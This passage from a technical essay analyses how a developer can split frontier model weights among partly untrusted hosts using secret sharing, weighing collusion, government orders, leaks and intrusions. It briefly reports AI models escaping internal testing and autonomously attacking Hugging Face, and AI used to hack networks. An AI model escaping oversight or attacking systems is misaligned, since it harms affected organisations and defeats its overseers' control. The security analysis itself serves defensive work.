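| *n* > 2(*c* + *t*) | A broadcast channel; small gains remain possible | 11 |
| *n* > *c* + *t* | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys; small gains remain possible | 6 |

A punishment is a strategy the other players can adopt that leaves every member of a coalition worse off than if the coalition had followed the protocol. Punishment explains why each rational host adds only 2 to the bound *n* > 2*c* + 3*t*, while each Byzantine host adds 3. In proving that the bound is necessary, Abraham and colleagues treat a rational player as a faulty machine that tries to avoid detection.

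Nine hosts satisfy only the last condition. A developer that picks its own hosts can easily provide the trusted directory. The small gains arise because someone might break the cryptography. If the model is worth a billion dollars to a host, even a one-in-a-million chance of obtaining it is worth a thousand dollars. Abraham and colleagues (2006) set the strength of the cryptography according to the players' utilities, so the developer again must estimate what the model is worth to a thief.

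Messages on the internet can arrive late, so a participant cannot tell a slow host from one that has stopped responding. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) studies this case. According to *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021), it shows that *n* > 4(*c* + *t*) is enough without further assumptions, and that *n* > 3*c* + 4*t* is enough if the players can punish deviations. The running example would need 21 hosts under the first bound and 19 under the second. Geffner and Halpern proved that the first bound cannot be improved, but left open whether the second can.

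An arrangement that falls below a bound may still be safe. The impossibility proofs show only that some equilibrium with a mediator has no equivalent without one. This may not be true of a particular service, so its developer could still find a protocol that works.

### Why the aims are reversed for weights

Rational secret sharing is meant to stop participants from withholding shares when the secret should be rebuilt, whereas a developer who stores weights with hosts worries that they will hand shares over. Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, point out that many other shared secrets do not fit Halpern and Teague's assumptions either. Those assumptions suit a map to buried treasure, which is worth more to each person the fewer people have it. A company that splits its signing key among executives wants them to sign documents with their shares and never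 to rebuild the key. An executive who withholds a share may be preventing a harmful document from going out.

Desmedt and Slinko model such cases by assuming that everyone benefits if the group acts and that each person who takes part incurs a small loss. Participation by a group just large enough to act is an equilibrium if each member's benefit exceeds this loss. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to take part, provided that nobody could gain by acting alone.

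The signing key is like the weights in that its holders should use it without rebuilding it. Desmedt and Slinko assume that the key itself is worthless to its holders "unless they want to engage in an illegal activity", but a developer has to plan for hosts who do want to.

Halpern and Teague's model describes hosts that have already decided to steal the weights. Suppose it takes *k* = 5 shares to reconstruct the weights, and the five commercial clouds agree to pool theirs. Each would like to receive the other four shares without giving its own to its competitors. If they hand over shares one at a time, the cloud that gives another the last share it needs gains nothing by doing so. Desmedt and Slinko prove that no such sequence is stable when each participant thinks ahead and the game ends as soon as someone learns the secret.

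This distrust gives the developer only a little protection, because the thieves could overcome it with Halpern and Teague's randomised rounds. The 2006 version by Abraham and colleagues would suit them better, since it tolerates coalitions and does not need an issuer to hand out new shares. With the payoffs of 5, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, that version takes about five attempts on average, although each attempt involves a joint computation. The thieves might also trust one another or use a go-between.

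In both papers, the issuer signs the shares so that nobody can pass off a false one. A developer might want to do the same to catch false shares when it rebuilds the model, but the signatures would also let colluding hosts check each other's shares. Without signatures, colluding hosts who received a false share might find that the rebuilt model did not work and not know which of them to blame. The developer can avoid helping them by keeping the means of checking shares to itself.

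Byzantine hosts need not share this distrust. Abraham and colleagues give "altruists", who prefer that more people learn the secret, as an example of players with unexpected utilities. Such players help when the goal is to rebuild the secret. In the running example, they are the staff of host 8, who want everyone to have the weights and would gladly send their share first.

### Definitions that carry over

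Resilience, immunity and robustness apply to any game, whatever the players' payoffs. A developer can therefore define a game in which hosts either keep their shares apart or pool them, with payoffs that include fees, fines and the value of a stolen model. Keeping shares apart is robust if no coalition of up to *c* rational hosts gains by pooling, even when *t* Byzantine hosts contribute their shares. Abraham and colleagues allow for such contributions in their 2006 paper by requiring that *t* + *c* be less than *k*, and this condition can also help the developer choose *k*.

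The stricter version of the definition, under which no member of a coalition may gain by deviating, is better for model weights because a buyer who wants the model badly enough can compensate every host that would otherwise lose from the theft.

However, a robust equilibrium protects only the players, and the developer may not be one of them. Suppose *k* is 3 and fines are so high that no cloud would want a stolen copy. The clouds have no reason to depart from the protocol, and they keep their fees whatever the Byzantine hosts do, so keeping shares apart is a robust equilibrium. Yet hosts 6 to 8 hold three shares and can rebuild the model. The developer can correct this by including itself among the players whose payoffs the Byzantine hosts must not lower. It could also follow Eliaz by listing the outcomes it can accept and checking that the Byzantine hosts cannot cause any others.

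Payoffs also have to reflect what each host learns. Geffner and Halpern describe a protocol in which the participants securely compute a function and then broadcast their private inputs. This protocol still counts as a robust replacement for a mediator if payoffs depend only on the answers that the participants announce, so Geffner and Halpern had to change the game to reward players for learning things they should not know. A developer that counts only fees and correct answers as payoffs could similarly approve a protocol that leaks the weights.

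### Theorems that do not carry over

The incentives in these protocols work because the participants want the secret and need each other to get it. If a participant cheats in a test round, the others stop and it loses its chance to learn the secret. This punishment does not hurt a coalition that has already rebuilt the model. Bounds that assume a punishment, such as *n* > 2*c* + 3*t*, therefore apply to weights only if the developer has another penalty that would leave such a coalition worse off.

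Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos's results must be applied to weights with particular care because their utility functions leave out what the adversary learns. They reason that the adversary is not rational and is not trying to learn anything. But a state that commands two hosts may be trying to learn the weights, and its success is the main harm to the developer. Part of their theorem is still useful when hosts run the model on shares: an adversary within the limit can either make everyone stop or learn only what the result reveals, which could be an answer to a customer's question. This guarantee assumes that the rational parties follow the protocol because they want the result, whereas a cloud that answers customers' questions wants its fee, and perhaps the model.

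Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos describe a "puppet strategy", in which a rational party sends its private input to the adversary and then obeys the adversary's instructions. They prove that this strategy survives the repeated elimination of inferior strategies. If all the other rational parties are puppets too, the adversary knows every input and can reward an obedient party with the result or punish a disobedient one. This should worry a developer, because a cloud that hands its share to a Byzantine host may be acting rationally even by this model's standards.

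Their theorem also requires that the adversary's inputs, combined with those of any one rational party, reveal nothing about the result. Otherwise that party could get what it wanted from the adversary and leave. Shares of the weights meet a similar condition when *t* + 1 is less than *k*, for example with three Byzantine hosts and *k* = 5. But if two clouds joined those hosts, the group would have the five shares needed to rebuild the model. The protocol relies on the threat to stop cooperating to deter the two clouds from colluding, and that threat no longer works once they can rebuild the model.

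Meeting the mediator bounds does not prevent this theft either. If an arrangement is already a robust equilibrium with a mediator, meeting the bounds means that hosts can replace the mediator without creating new reasons to cheat. But two clouds and three Byzantine hosts hold five shares before anyone sends a protocol message, and a mediator could not stop them from pooling them. Adding hosts would satisfy the stricter bounds in the table, but if *k* stayed at 5, the same five hosts could still rebuild the model.

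## Deciding which hosts to count as Byzantine

The models described so far take the number of Byzantine hosts, *t*, as given. In practice, a developer has to work out *t* from what it can learn about companies, governments and employees. It can call a host rational only if it knows the host's utility function. A host fails that test if someone else makes its decisions, if whoever makes its decisions doesn't care about the planned fines, or if it wants something other than money.

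### Three questions about each host

1. Who can order the host to act? The developer lists everyone who could make the host release its share, including owners, a parent company, governments, and any administrator or supplier with access to its machines.
2. Can a penalty reach whoever decides? A fine on a company hurts its shareholders. It hardly touches a ministry that gives the company an order, or an employee who has already decided to quit.
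3. Does profit explain the host's past conduct? The developer looks for occasions when the host gave up money and asks what it got in return.

A host counts as Byzantine if someone the penalty can't affect can order it to release its share and it can't realistically refuse. It also counts as Byzantine if the people who control the share have harmed a customer or employer even when doing so left themselves worse off. A host that has kept its promises even when doing so left it worse off may be altruistic, and the rest are rational. If the developer can't find out whether a host meets one of these conditions, it should assume the worse answer.

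In the running example, suppose hosts 1 to 5 are in five different countries with independent courts, and that two engineers at host 8 once published a former employer's model and lost their jobs over it.

| Hosts | Who can order them | Can a penalty reach the decision-maker? | Does profit explain past conduct? | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Their owners, or a government if a court agrees | Yes, the owners | Yes | Rational |
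| 6–7 | One foreign state | No | Yes, so far | Byzantine |
| 8 | Its directors, but the engineers can copy the share | Only the directors | No | Byzantine |
| 9 | Its board | Yes, though it has little to lose | No, it has honoured agreements at a loss | Altruistic |

Hosts 6 and 7 show why a good record is not enough, since the state may simply never have asked them for anything.

### What governments can demand

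Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand this help, and Article 16 lets their officers enter restricted premises and examine or take files. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 25 provides for compensation to organisations that lose property by helping, so a host might try to recover the fine it paid for breaking its contract with the developer.

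The law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights (Article 8) and lets anyone report or sue them for exceeding their powers (Article 27). But a host that must keep the request secret can't warn the developer, and it risks punishment if it refuses to comply while a complaint is pending. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as codifying existing practice, and the agencies as serving Party rule and the state's economic and social interests. A leading foreign AI model would plausibly be of economic interest. Article 41 of China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) separately requires certain companies, including internet service providers, to help with espionage investigations.

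The US government can also obtain data through the company that holds it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider that receives a valid US order must hand over customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress was debating again in May 2026, is meant for gathering intelligence, not criminal evidence. It lets the government require communications companies to help it collect information on foreigners outside the United States without a separate warrant for each target.

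Cloud companies have had to tell French parliamentary inquiries under oath how they would respond to such orders. In June 2025 a Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French public data would never go to the American authorities. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*, he admitted that Microsoft would have to provide the data if it received a legitimate American court order. He added that this had not happened to any European company or public body since Microsoft began publishing figures on government requests in 2013.

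On 13 May 2026 a National Assembly inquiry asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon whether they would have to hand over data once every appeal had failed. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records their answers:

- Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, replied that Microsoft contests such requests in court and has never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. For private companies, she mentioned one case in the past three years. That is hard to square with what Carniaux said, unless the case came later or the company was not European.
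- Arnaud David of Amazon Web Services called the question hypothetical, because Amazon had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.
- Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud replied that Google cooperates with judges wherever it operates, whether they are German, Canadian, Chilean, American or French.

The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, took the failure of the other two companies to answer yes or no as a yes.

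A developer still cannot find out whether a host has received a secret order. Geraud de Lescazes testified that American law prevents Google from discussing FISA requests, and that the company's published figures give only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. David maintained that Amazon's figures include secret requests, but the inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, doubted that any company could publish an exact count of them. The developer should therefore give more weight to what a government could order than to a host's statement that it has never handed anything over.

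Microsoft and Amazon also argued that they cannot hand over data they cannot read, for instance when the customer keeps the encryption keys. A developer could encrypt each share before giving it to a host, but the weights would then depend on whoever keeps the keys. Encryption also doesn't hide a share from a host that computes on it, unless the host uses sealed hardware. Amazon's own engineers design the hardware it relies on for this.

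A government may also be able to order changes to the system itself. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice if a judicial commissioner approves. The notice requires the operator to remain able to comply with future warrants, which can include being able to remove encryption that the operator itself applied. The operator may not reveal the notice without permission. Because the Act is about communications, a host could argue that it does not cover a stored share of an AI model, but the host might have to argue this in secret.

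A host's ability to refuse a government order while an independent court reviews it is a more useful test than whether these laws apply to it. Almost every host has a government that can compel it, so a strict reading of the laws would make almost every host Byzantine. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft had won a case in an American federal court over a FISA order. Hosts 6 and 7 cannot hold off an order through an independent court.

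The developer should apply this test to its own government as strictly as to any other. A Chinese developer has the same reasons as an American one to worry about Chinese clouds. European governments have cross-border powers too. De Bilbao pointed to the European Union's e-evidence regulation, which lets an authority in one member state order a cloud company to produce evidence wherever it is stored.

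However, a home government can also order the developer to hand over the model. If the developer keeps a full copy, splitting the weights among hosts offers no protection against such an order. The government would gain only secrecy by going to the hosts instead.

It can be hard to tell whether a host is acting under state control or for profit. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of training their models on billions of tokens of output from American ones. One of the six is Alibaba, which also runs a large cloud business. The agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, but that does not mean the government ordered it, and the savings in time and money are enough to explain the companies' conduct. On this evidence alone,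 Alibaba would count as a rational host that places a high value on a rival's model. The reason to count it as Byzantine would be that the government could give it orders.

### Leaks without an evident profit motive

Two leaks of complete models show that people sometimes give weights away for no obvious gain. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, which let anyone get a copy. The leaker's motive is unknown, and there is no sign that they made money from it.

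In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that it behaved like models from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an early Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral was in a position to know that the leak came from a customer's employee, but "over-enthusiastic" may be only Mensch's guess at the employee's motive, or a polite way of describing it.

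Neither case proves an ideological motive, since a joke or a wish for attention would explain them equally well. The developer does not need to know which it was, because it can't assign a monetary value to any of these motives. More importantly, on Mensch's account, a single employee leaked Miqu, and the customer had no evident reason to want it leaked. A developer should therefore ask each host how many people could copy the share on their own. If two people from different departments must approve every access, nobody could, and one person's convictions are much less dangerous.

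People's opinions are a poor guide to whether they will leak. Supporting open weights is common and respectable. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, mention an open letter on the importance of open-weight models, and several of the largest technology companies also support them. Hardly any of these supporters will leak a model. If the developer counted a host as Byzantine whenever its staff had signed such a letter, it would rule out many good hosts and still miss a leaker who had signed nothing. Host 8 counts as Byzantine because its engineers have already published a model and lost their jobs for it.

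Whoever leaked LLaMA or Miqu had the whole model, but an engineer at host 8 could leak only one share. If the engineer posted that share online and *k* = 5, any four other hosts could combine it with their own shares to rebuild the model. The developer would at least know that the leak came from host 8, because no two hosts hold the same share.

### Hosts taken over by an intruder

A rational host becomes Byzantine when someone breaks into it. An intruder with administrator access can copy the share while the host keeps earning fees and passing audits. The host's owners still want to avoid the fine, but they no longer control the share. The fine can only help before the break-in, by giving the owners a reason to spend more on security.

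On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that used RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). According to the article, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups, but keeping out skilled hackers working for a government requires level 4 or 5.

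Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in a risk report published in August, Anthropic had said that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could yet defend against them. This admission supports the same conclusion as the anonymous ratings and is better evidence for it.

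The reviews covered developers, and cloud companies may be better defended. But TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study concluding that attackers could steal models from today's top AI data centres, and probably from the most advanced ones under construction. The developer's own weaknesses also matter. If it splits the weights among nine hosts but keeps a full copy on a system that a state can break into, the state does not need to attack the hosts.

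AI is also making break-ins easier. CBS News reported that researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used an Anthropic model to hack OpenAI (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a well-guarded cloud would be harder to break into. Still, many more people may soon be able to carry out attacks that once needed a team of specialists.

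Sometimes no person chooses the target. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, the models had escaped from internal testing. A developer that considered only which people might want to attack a host would have missed this threat.

The developer can identify hosts 6 to 8 as Byzantine in advance, but it can't know which of the five clouds an intruder will break into next. Three is therefore the minimum number of Byzantine hosts, and a careful developer would plan for at least four.

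### Hosts that fail together

Hosts that look independent may share a government, a supplier or an administrator. This matters a lot for the clouds that the developer counts as rational, because a single order or break-in could make several of them Byzantine at once. A link between hosts 6 and 7 makes no difference, because the developer already assumes that Byzantine hosts cooperate.

Suppose *k* is 5 and the three Byzantine hosts have pooled their shares, so they need two more. If each of the five clouds has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least two in the same year is

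1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.4%.

Now suppose all five clouds use the same remote-management company, and anyone who breaks into that company can enter them all. If the company also has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, the chance of losing the model rises to at least 2%, about five times what it was, even though the clouds themselves are no less secure.

Attackers look for such links. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a back door in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. A shared administrator is just as dangerous. In 2022 thieves who broke into one company gained five of the Ronin blockchain bridge's nine keys.

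Even without a shared supplier, a single attacker can target many hosts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude against more than 30 organisations, with AI agents doing up to 90% of the work. A campaign of that size could target all nine hosts, and the same attacker would hold all the shares it collected. This weakens the argument that intruders who break into different hosts may be unable to coordinate.

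A shared government is the hardest link between hosts to avoid. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 70% of the European cloud market, as Latombe noted at the French hearing. The running example has five clouds in five countries, but all three of these companies are American, so if they were hosts 1 to 3, one government could send orders to three of the five hosts.

French companies have set up clouds that are meant to be beyond the reach of American law. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs on Google's technology, but Google has only an observer's seat, with no vote or veto. Orange and Capgemini created a similar service, Bleu, with Microsoft's technology. Using these services changes which government might be able to give the host orders. The French state, for example, is the largest shareholder in Thales. If a developer placed one share with Google Cloud and another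 with S3NS, the hosts would be under different governments, but a serious flaw in Google's software could still expose both shares.

To find these links, the developer can ask each host who owns it, which governments can compel it, who supplies its hardware and software, and who can log in remotely. The developer then counts how many rational hosts each government, supplier or administrator could reach, and adds the largest count to *t*. With five separate clouds, the total is 1 + 3 = 4, one short of the five shares needed to rebuild the model. With three American clouds, it is 3 + 3 = 6, more than enough.

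The total is pessimistic when a government is what links the hosts. The US government is unlikely to pool shares with the foreign state behind hosts 6 and 7, and without shares from those hosts or host 8, it would have only three. But an intruder who breaks into a shared supplier could be working for that same foreign state, and could then pool shares with hosts 6 and 7.

### Counting too many or too few

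If the developer counts too few hosts as Byzantine, it will underestimate how easily hosts could steal the model. Suppose *k* = 5 and the developer mistakes host 7 for a rational host. It would think that the Byzantine hosts needed three rational partners, when they needed only two, and might set its fines to deter groups of three.

Counting too many hosts as Byzantine can also make the service easier to stop, because each host added to the count is a reason to raise *k*. If the developer became suspicious of two of the clouds and raised *k* from 5 to 7, hosts 6 to 8 could stop the service by withholding their shares, because the six remaining shares would have been enough when *k* was 5 but not when it is 7.

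Avoiding suspect hosts altogether can also be expensive, as France found with its national health data platform. The Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route* calls the decision to host the platform with Microsoft a clear error, because American law could expose the data. Internal documents suggested that a French alternative met the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The health ministry maintained that only Microsoft met all of its requirements. Microsoft was supposed to host the platform for two years, but six years after the launch, the move to a French host still seemed far off. The inquiry expected the move to cost far more than choosing a French host at the start.

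The developer should count a host as Byzantine when in doubt, because a stopped service can be restarted but theft can't be undone. This stops helping once *k* is so high that the Byzantine hosts can shut down the service by themselves. With nine hosts, three of them Byzantine, that happens at *k* = 7. At that point, replacing a doubtful host is better than raising *k* further. If the developer replaced host 7 with a cloud in a sixth country with independent courts, *t* would fall to 2, and the foreign state would have one share instead of two.

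## Setting the number of shares needed to rebuild the weights

Once the developer has estimated *t*, it can choose *k*. With nine hosts, three of them Byzantine, the best choice for stored shares is *k* = 6. Even then, three of the five commercial clouds could steal the weights by colluding with the three Byzantine hosts.

### Secrecy and availability

The developer has to assume that Byzantine hosts will give their shares to anyone who can use them. A coalition of *c* rational hosts then has *t* + *c* shares, so the weights stay secret only if

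*t* + *c* < *k*.

This is the condition that Abraham and colleagues attached to their secret-sharing results in 2006. Byzantine hosts may also do the opposite and withhold their shares. The developer can then count on only *n* − *t* shares, so it can rebuild the weights only if

*k* ≤ *n* − *t*.

The secrecy condition means that *k* is at least *t* + *c* + 1, and the availability condition means that this number can't exceed *n* − *t*. Together they give

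*c* ≤ *n* − 2*t* − 1.

In the running example, *k* can be at most 6 and *c* at most 9 − 6 − 1 = 2. The weights are safe if two clouds collude, but a third cloud would bring the total to six shares. The fines therefore have to deter all ten possible groups of three clouds out of the five.

Someone could rebuild the model if only three hosts broke their contracts, and three companies can reach a secret agreement more easily than six. A developer that mistook hosts 6 to 8 for profit-seekers, and believed its fines deterred them, would wrongly conclude that six hosts had to break their contracts.

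The availability condition assumes that the clouds hand over their shares when asked. At *k* = 6, if the Byzantine hosts withhold their shares, the developer needs all six of the others, and any one cloud could hold out for a higher fee. To tolerate holdouts by *c* clouds as well, the developer needs *k* ≤ *n* − *t* − *c*, which leaves *k* = 5 with *c* = 1. A developer with its own copy of the weights doesn't have to give in to a holdout, so it can choose *k* = 6.

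*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) recommends *n* = 2*k* − 1, which also gives *k* = 5 for nine hosts. The owner can then lose four shares and still recover the secret, and a thief who steals four learns nothing about it. This choice suits an owner who fears loss and theft equally, but for a frontier model theft is worse.

A different way of splitting the weights would not remove the conflict between secrecy and availability. Suppose every host belongs to a group that must never be able to rebuild the weights or to a group that might withhold its shares. If the second group withholds, only members of the first are left. If they can rebuild the weights to keep the service running, they can also rebuild them to steal them. Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, in *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, proved that no scheme works once the number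 of hosts that may collude and the number that may withhold add up to *n* or more. With *n* = 9 and *k* = 6, five hosts may collude and three may withhold, so the total is eight, one below that limit.

### When Byzantine hosts publish their shares

Suppose hosts 6 to 8 post their shares online instead of passing them to chosen partners. The thieves still need three more shares, but the clouds no longer have to find the Byzantine hosts, pay them or worry that they will expose the deal. An intruder who breaks into any three of the other six hosts can now also rebuild the model without dealing with anyone. If the hosts hold shares of only an encryption key, each share is a few dozen characters long and fits in a forum post, but whoever reads it also needs the encrypted weights.

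Publication at least alerts the developer, which can then issue new shares. Shamir pointed out that the owner can pick a new random polynomial with the same secret as its constant term, and that old and new shares don't combine. But any three of the unpublished old shares still rebuild the model when combined with the three online, so at least four of the six remaining hosts have to delete theirs. If host 9 deletes its share, three of the clouds must do the same, and the developer can't check that they kept no copy.

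### Wrong shares

A Byzantine host can also send a false share. If the developer can't check individual shares, it has to look for the polynomial that fits the most of them. The true polynomial fits the *n* − *t* honest shares. A false one can fit all *t* false shares and up to *k* − 1 honest ones, because two different polynomials of degree *k* − 1 can agree at no more than *k* − 1 points. The true polynomial is certain to fit more shares only if *n* − *t* > *t* + *k* − 1, which means

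*k* ≤ *n* − 2*t*.

In the running example *k* could be at most 3, but then the three Byzantine hosts could rebuild the model by themselves.

At *k* = 6, the three dishonest hosts could even make an honest host look like the liar. They choose a polynomial of degree 5 that is zero at the positions of five honest hosts and nonzero at the sixth. Each dishonest host then adds the polynomial's value at its own position to its share, which it can do without knowing anyone else's share. Eight of the nine shares, five honest and three false, now lie on a single polynomial that gives the wrong secret, and the one share that doesn't fit belongs to the sixth honest host.

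*A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (Asharov and Lindell, 2011) explains the limit by treating Shamir's shares as a Reed–Solomon code, which is an error-correcting code. It can correct up to (*n* − *k*)/2 wrong shares, rounded down, which is one when nine hosts use *k* = 6. The developer needs more than 3*t* hosts to correct *t* wrong shares and also keep the weights secret from *t* Byzantine hosts. It would need twelve hosts to allow for a coalition of two clouds as well.

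The developer can easily guard against false stored shares by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each share and discarding any returned share that doesn't match. A false share then does no more harm than a missing one, so the upper limit on *k* is 6 again.

Abraham and colleagues use an older check that works however much computing power the host has. Suppose a host's share is 5, counting modulo 11. The developer picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and calculates 4 × 5 + 2 = 22, which is 0 modulo 11. It gives the host the 2 and keeps the 4 and the 0. When the host returns its share and its number, the developer repeats the calculation and compares the results. To pass off a 6 as its share, the host would have to return a 9 with it, since 4 × 6 + 9 = 33 is also 0 modulo 11. But the host doesn't know the 4, so it has a one in eleven chance of guessing correctly. With a 61-bit prime in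 place of 11, the chance is less than one in two quintillion.

### Computing on shares

Fingerprints of the stored shares don't help when hosts run the model, because the hosts produce new shares at every step. Multiplication also needs more hosts. The product of two polynomials of degree *k* − 1 has degree 2*k* − 2, and it takes 2*k* − 1 points to determine it, so in the standard method 2*k* − 1 hosts have to respond at each multiplication.

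With *k* = 6, eleven hosts would have to respond, so nine hosts couldn't run the model even if they all cooperated. With *k* = 5, all nine would have to respond. The lowest *k* that prevents three Byzantine hosts from rebuilding the weights is 4, which requires seven hosts to respond, and the developer can rely on only six. Hosts 6 to 8 could therefore stop the service at any time by not responding.

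In general, *k* must be at least *t* + 1, and 2*k* − 1 can't exceed *n* − *t*. Both conditions can hold only if *t* < *n*/3, the same limit as for wrong shares. Asharov and Lindell stress that this limit isn't specific to one method. If a third or more of the hosts are Byzantine and hosts can only send each other private messages, the honest hosts can't be sure of agreeing on what a given host told them.

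A broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message, removes that obstacle. If a negligible chance of error is acceptable, hosts can then compute safely as long as fewer than half of them are corrupt. They hold shares of one another's shares, so they can fill in for a host that goes silent. The developer could provide the channel by running a message board that every host reads. In the running example, *k* would be 5 and the arrangement could withstand three Byzantine hosts and one colluding cloud. A second colluding cloud would break it, whereas stored shares can withstand two.

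Existing systems for running neural networks don't offer this much protection. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most designs that assume an honest majority have three or four parties and tolerate one corrupt party. The paper's own system allows many more parties but assumes that all of them follow the protocol. It packs several secrets into one polynomial, which cuts total communication by a factor of up to 6.8 compared with an earlier system. But each extra secret in a polynomial lowers the number of hosts that can pool their shares without learning anything by one. With nine hosts and two secrets per polynomial, that number is three instead of four, so the three Byzantine hosts and a single cloud could together learn something about the weights.

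### Protocols that one host can stop

Other protocols keep the weights secret even if all hosts but one are corrupt. These protocols correspond to *k* = *n*, so in the running example, eight hosts could pool everything they have and learn nothing about the weights. The drawback, as Ishai and colleagues explain, is that any single host can stop the computation, sometimes after seeing the result but before the others see it. They compare this to an election that any voter can disrupt.

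Ishai and colleagues showed that one protocol can partly combine the strengths of both kinds for a single computation. The hosts are sure to finish if only a minority is malicious, and the inputs stay private if any number of hosts pool their information but otherwise follow the protocol. They also proved that no protocol can provide both guarantees for a service that keeps a secret from one use to the next. A hosted model is such a service because its hosts use the same shares of the weights for every query.

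A semi-trusted third party can get around this. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) adds one to a protocol in which *k* = *n*. If a host refuses to reveal a share, the third party and any honest host can combine what they hold to recover it, and everyone can identify the host that refused. The developer could be the third party, since it already knows the weights, but it would have to be available whenever a host failed. If another company took the role, it and one Byzantine host might together recover shares they should not see.

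### Named groups in place of counts

A developer that sets *t* = 3 prepares for any three hosts to be Byzantine, even though it has three particular hosts in mind. In 1997 Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the count with an adversary structure, a list of the groups of hosts whose joint cheating the system must withstand. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer summarise the results in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*. If cheating hosts only pool what they see, the hosts can compute anything securely as long as no two groups on the list together include every host. If cheating hosts may do anything, no three groups may together include every host. When the list consists of all groups of *t* hosts, these conditions become *t* < *n*/2 and *t* < *n*/3.

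Knowing the names of the hosts that one state commands also helps with stored shares. One state commands hosts 6 and 7, so it can withhold both shares or hand over both, and the developer gains nothing by making them different. If the developer gives both hosts the same share, there are eight different shares, and the Byzantine hosts have two of them. With *n* = 8 and *t* = 2 in the earlier formulas, *k* can still be 6 but *c* rises from 2 to 3, so the thieves need four clouds instead of three. A slight drawback is that if the share appears online, the developer can't tell which of the two hosts leaked it.

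Shamir suggested giving more shares to people the owner trusts more. In his example, a company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and any three shares are enough to sign a cheque.

By the same reasoning, if the developer is certain that a host is Byzantine, it should give that host no share. If the developer dropped hosts 6 to 8 and set *k* to 5, the other six could still rebuild the weights after losing any one host, and any four of them could collude without learning anything. The developer may still keep suspect hosts for reasons these formulas leave out. It may need a host in the foreign state's territory, or it may think betrayal is possible but unlikely.

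For computation, Fitzi and colleagues divide each group on the list into two kinds of host: those that may do anything, and those that follow the protocol but share what they see. Clouds that secretly collude while still earning their fees fit the second kind. Computation with no chance of error is possible if no two whole groups, plus the first kind of host from a third group, include every host.

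In the running example, hosts 6 to 8 are Byzantine, meaning they may do anything, and any two of the other six may collude by secretly sharing information. Two groups, each made up of the Byzantine hosts and a colluding pair, include at most seven different hosts. A third group counts only the Byzantine hosts, which are again hosts 6 to 8, so the total stays at seven and nine hosts are enough. A developer that knew there were three Byzantine hosts and two colluding ones, but not which hosts were Byzantine, would have to allow for 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 different hosts, so it would need 14.

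This advantage depends on correctly identifying which hosts an intruder might control. If an intruder might also control any one of the other six, the arrangement can withstand only one colluding host rather than two.

The work grows with the number of groups on the list, and some lists grow exponentially with the number of hosts. Shamir opened his paper with a physical version of the problem, in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They need 462 ordinary locks, one for every group of five, and each scientist needs 252 keys. The list for the running example has only 15 groups, one for each pair of hosts that might collude.

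### When the number of Byzantine hosts is uncertain

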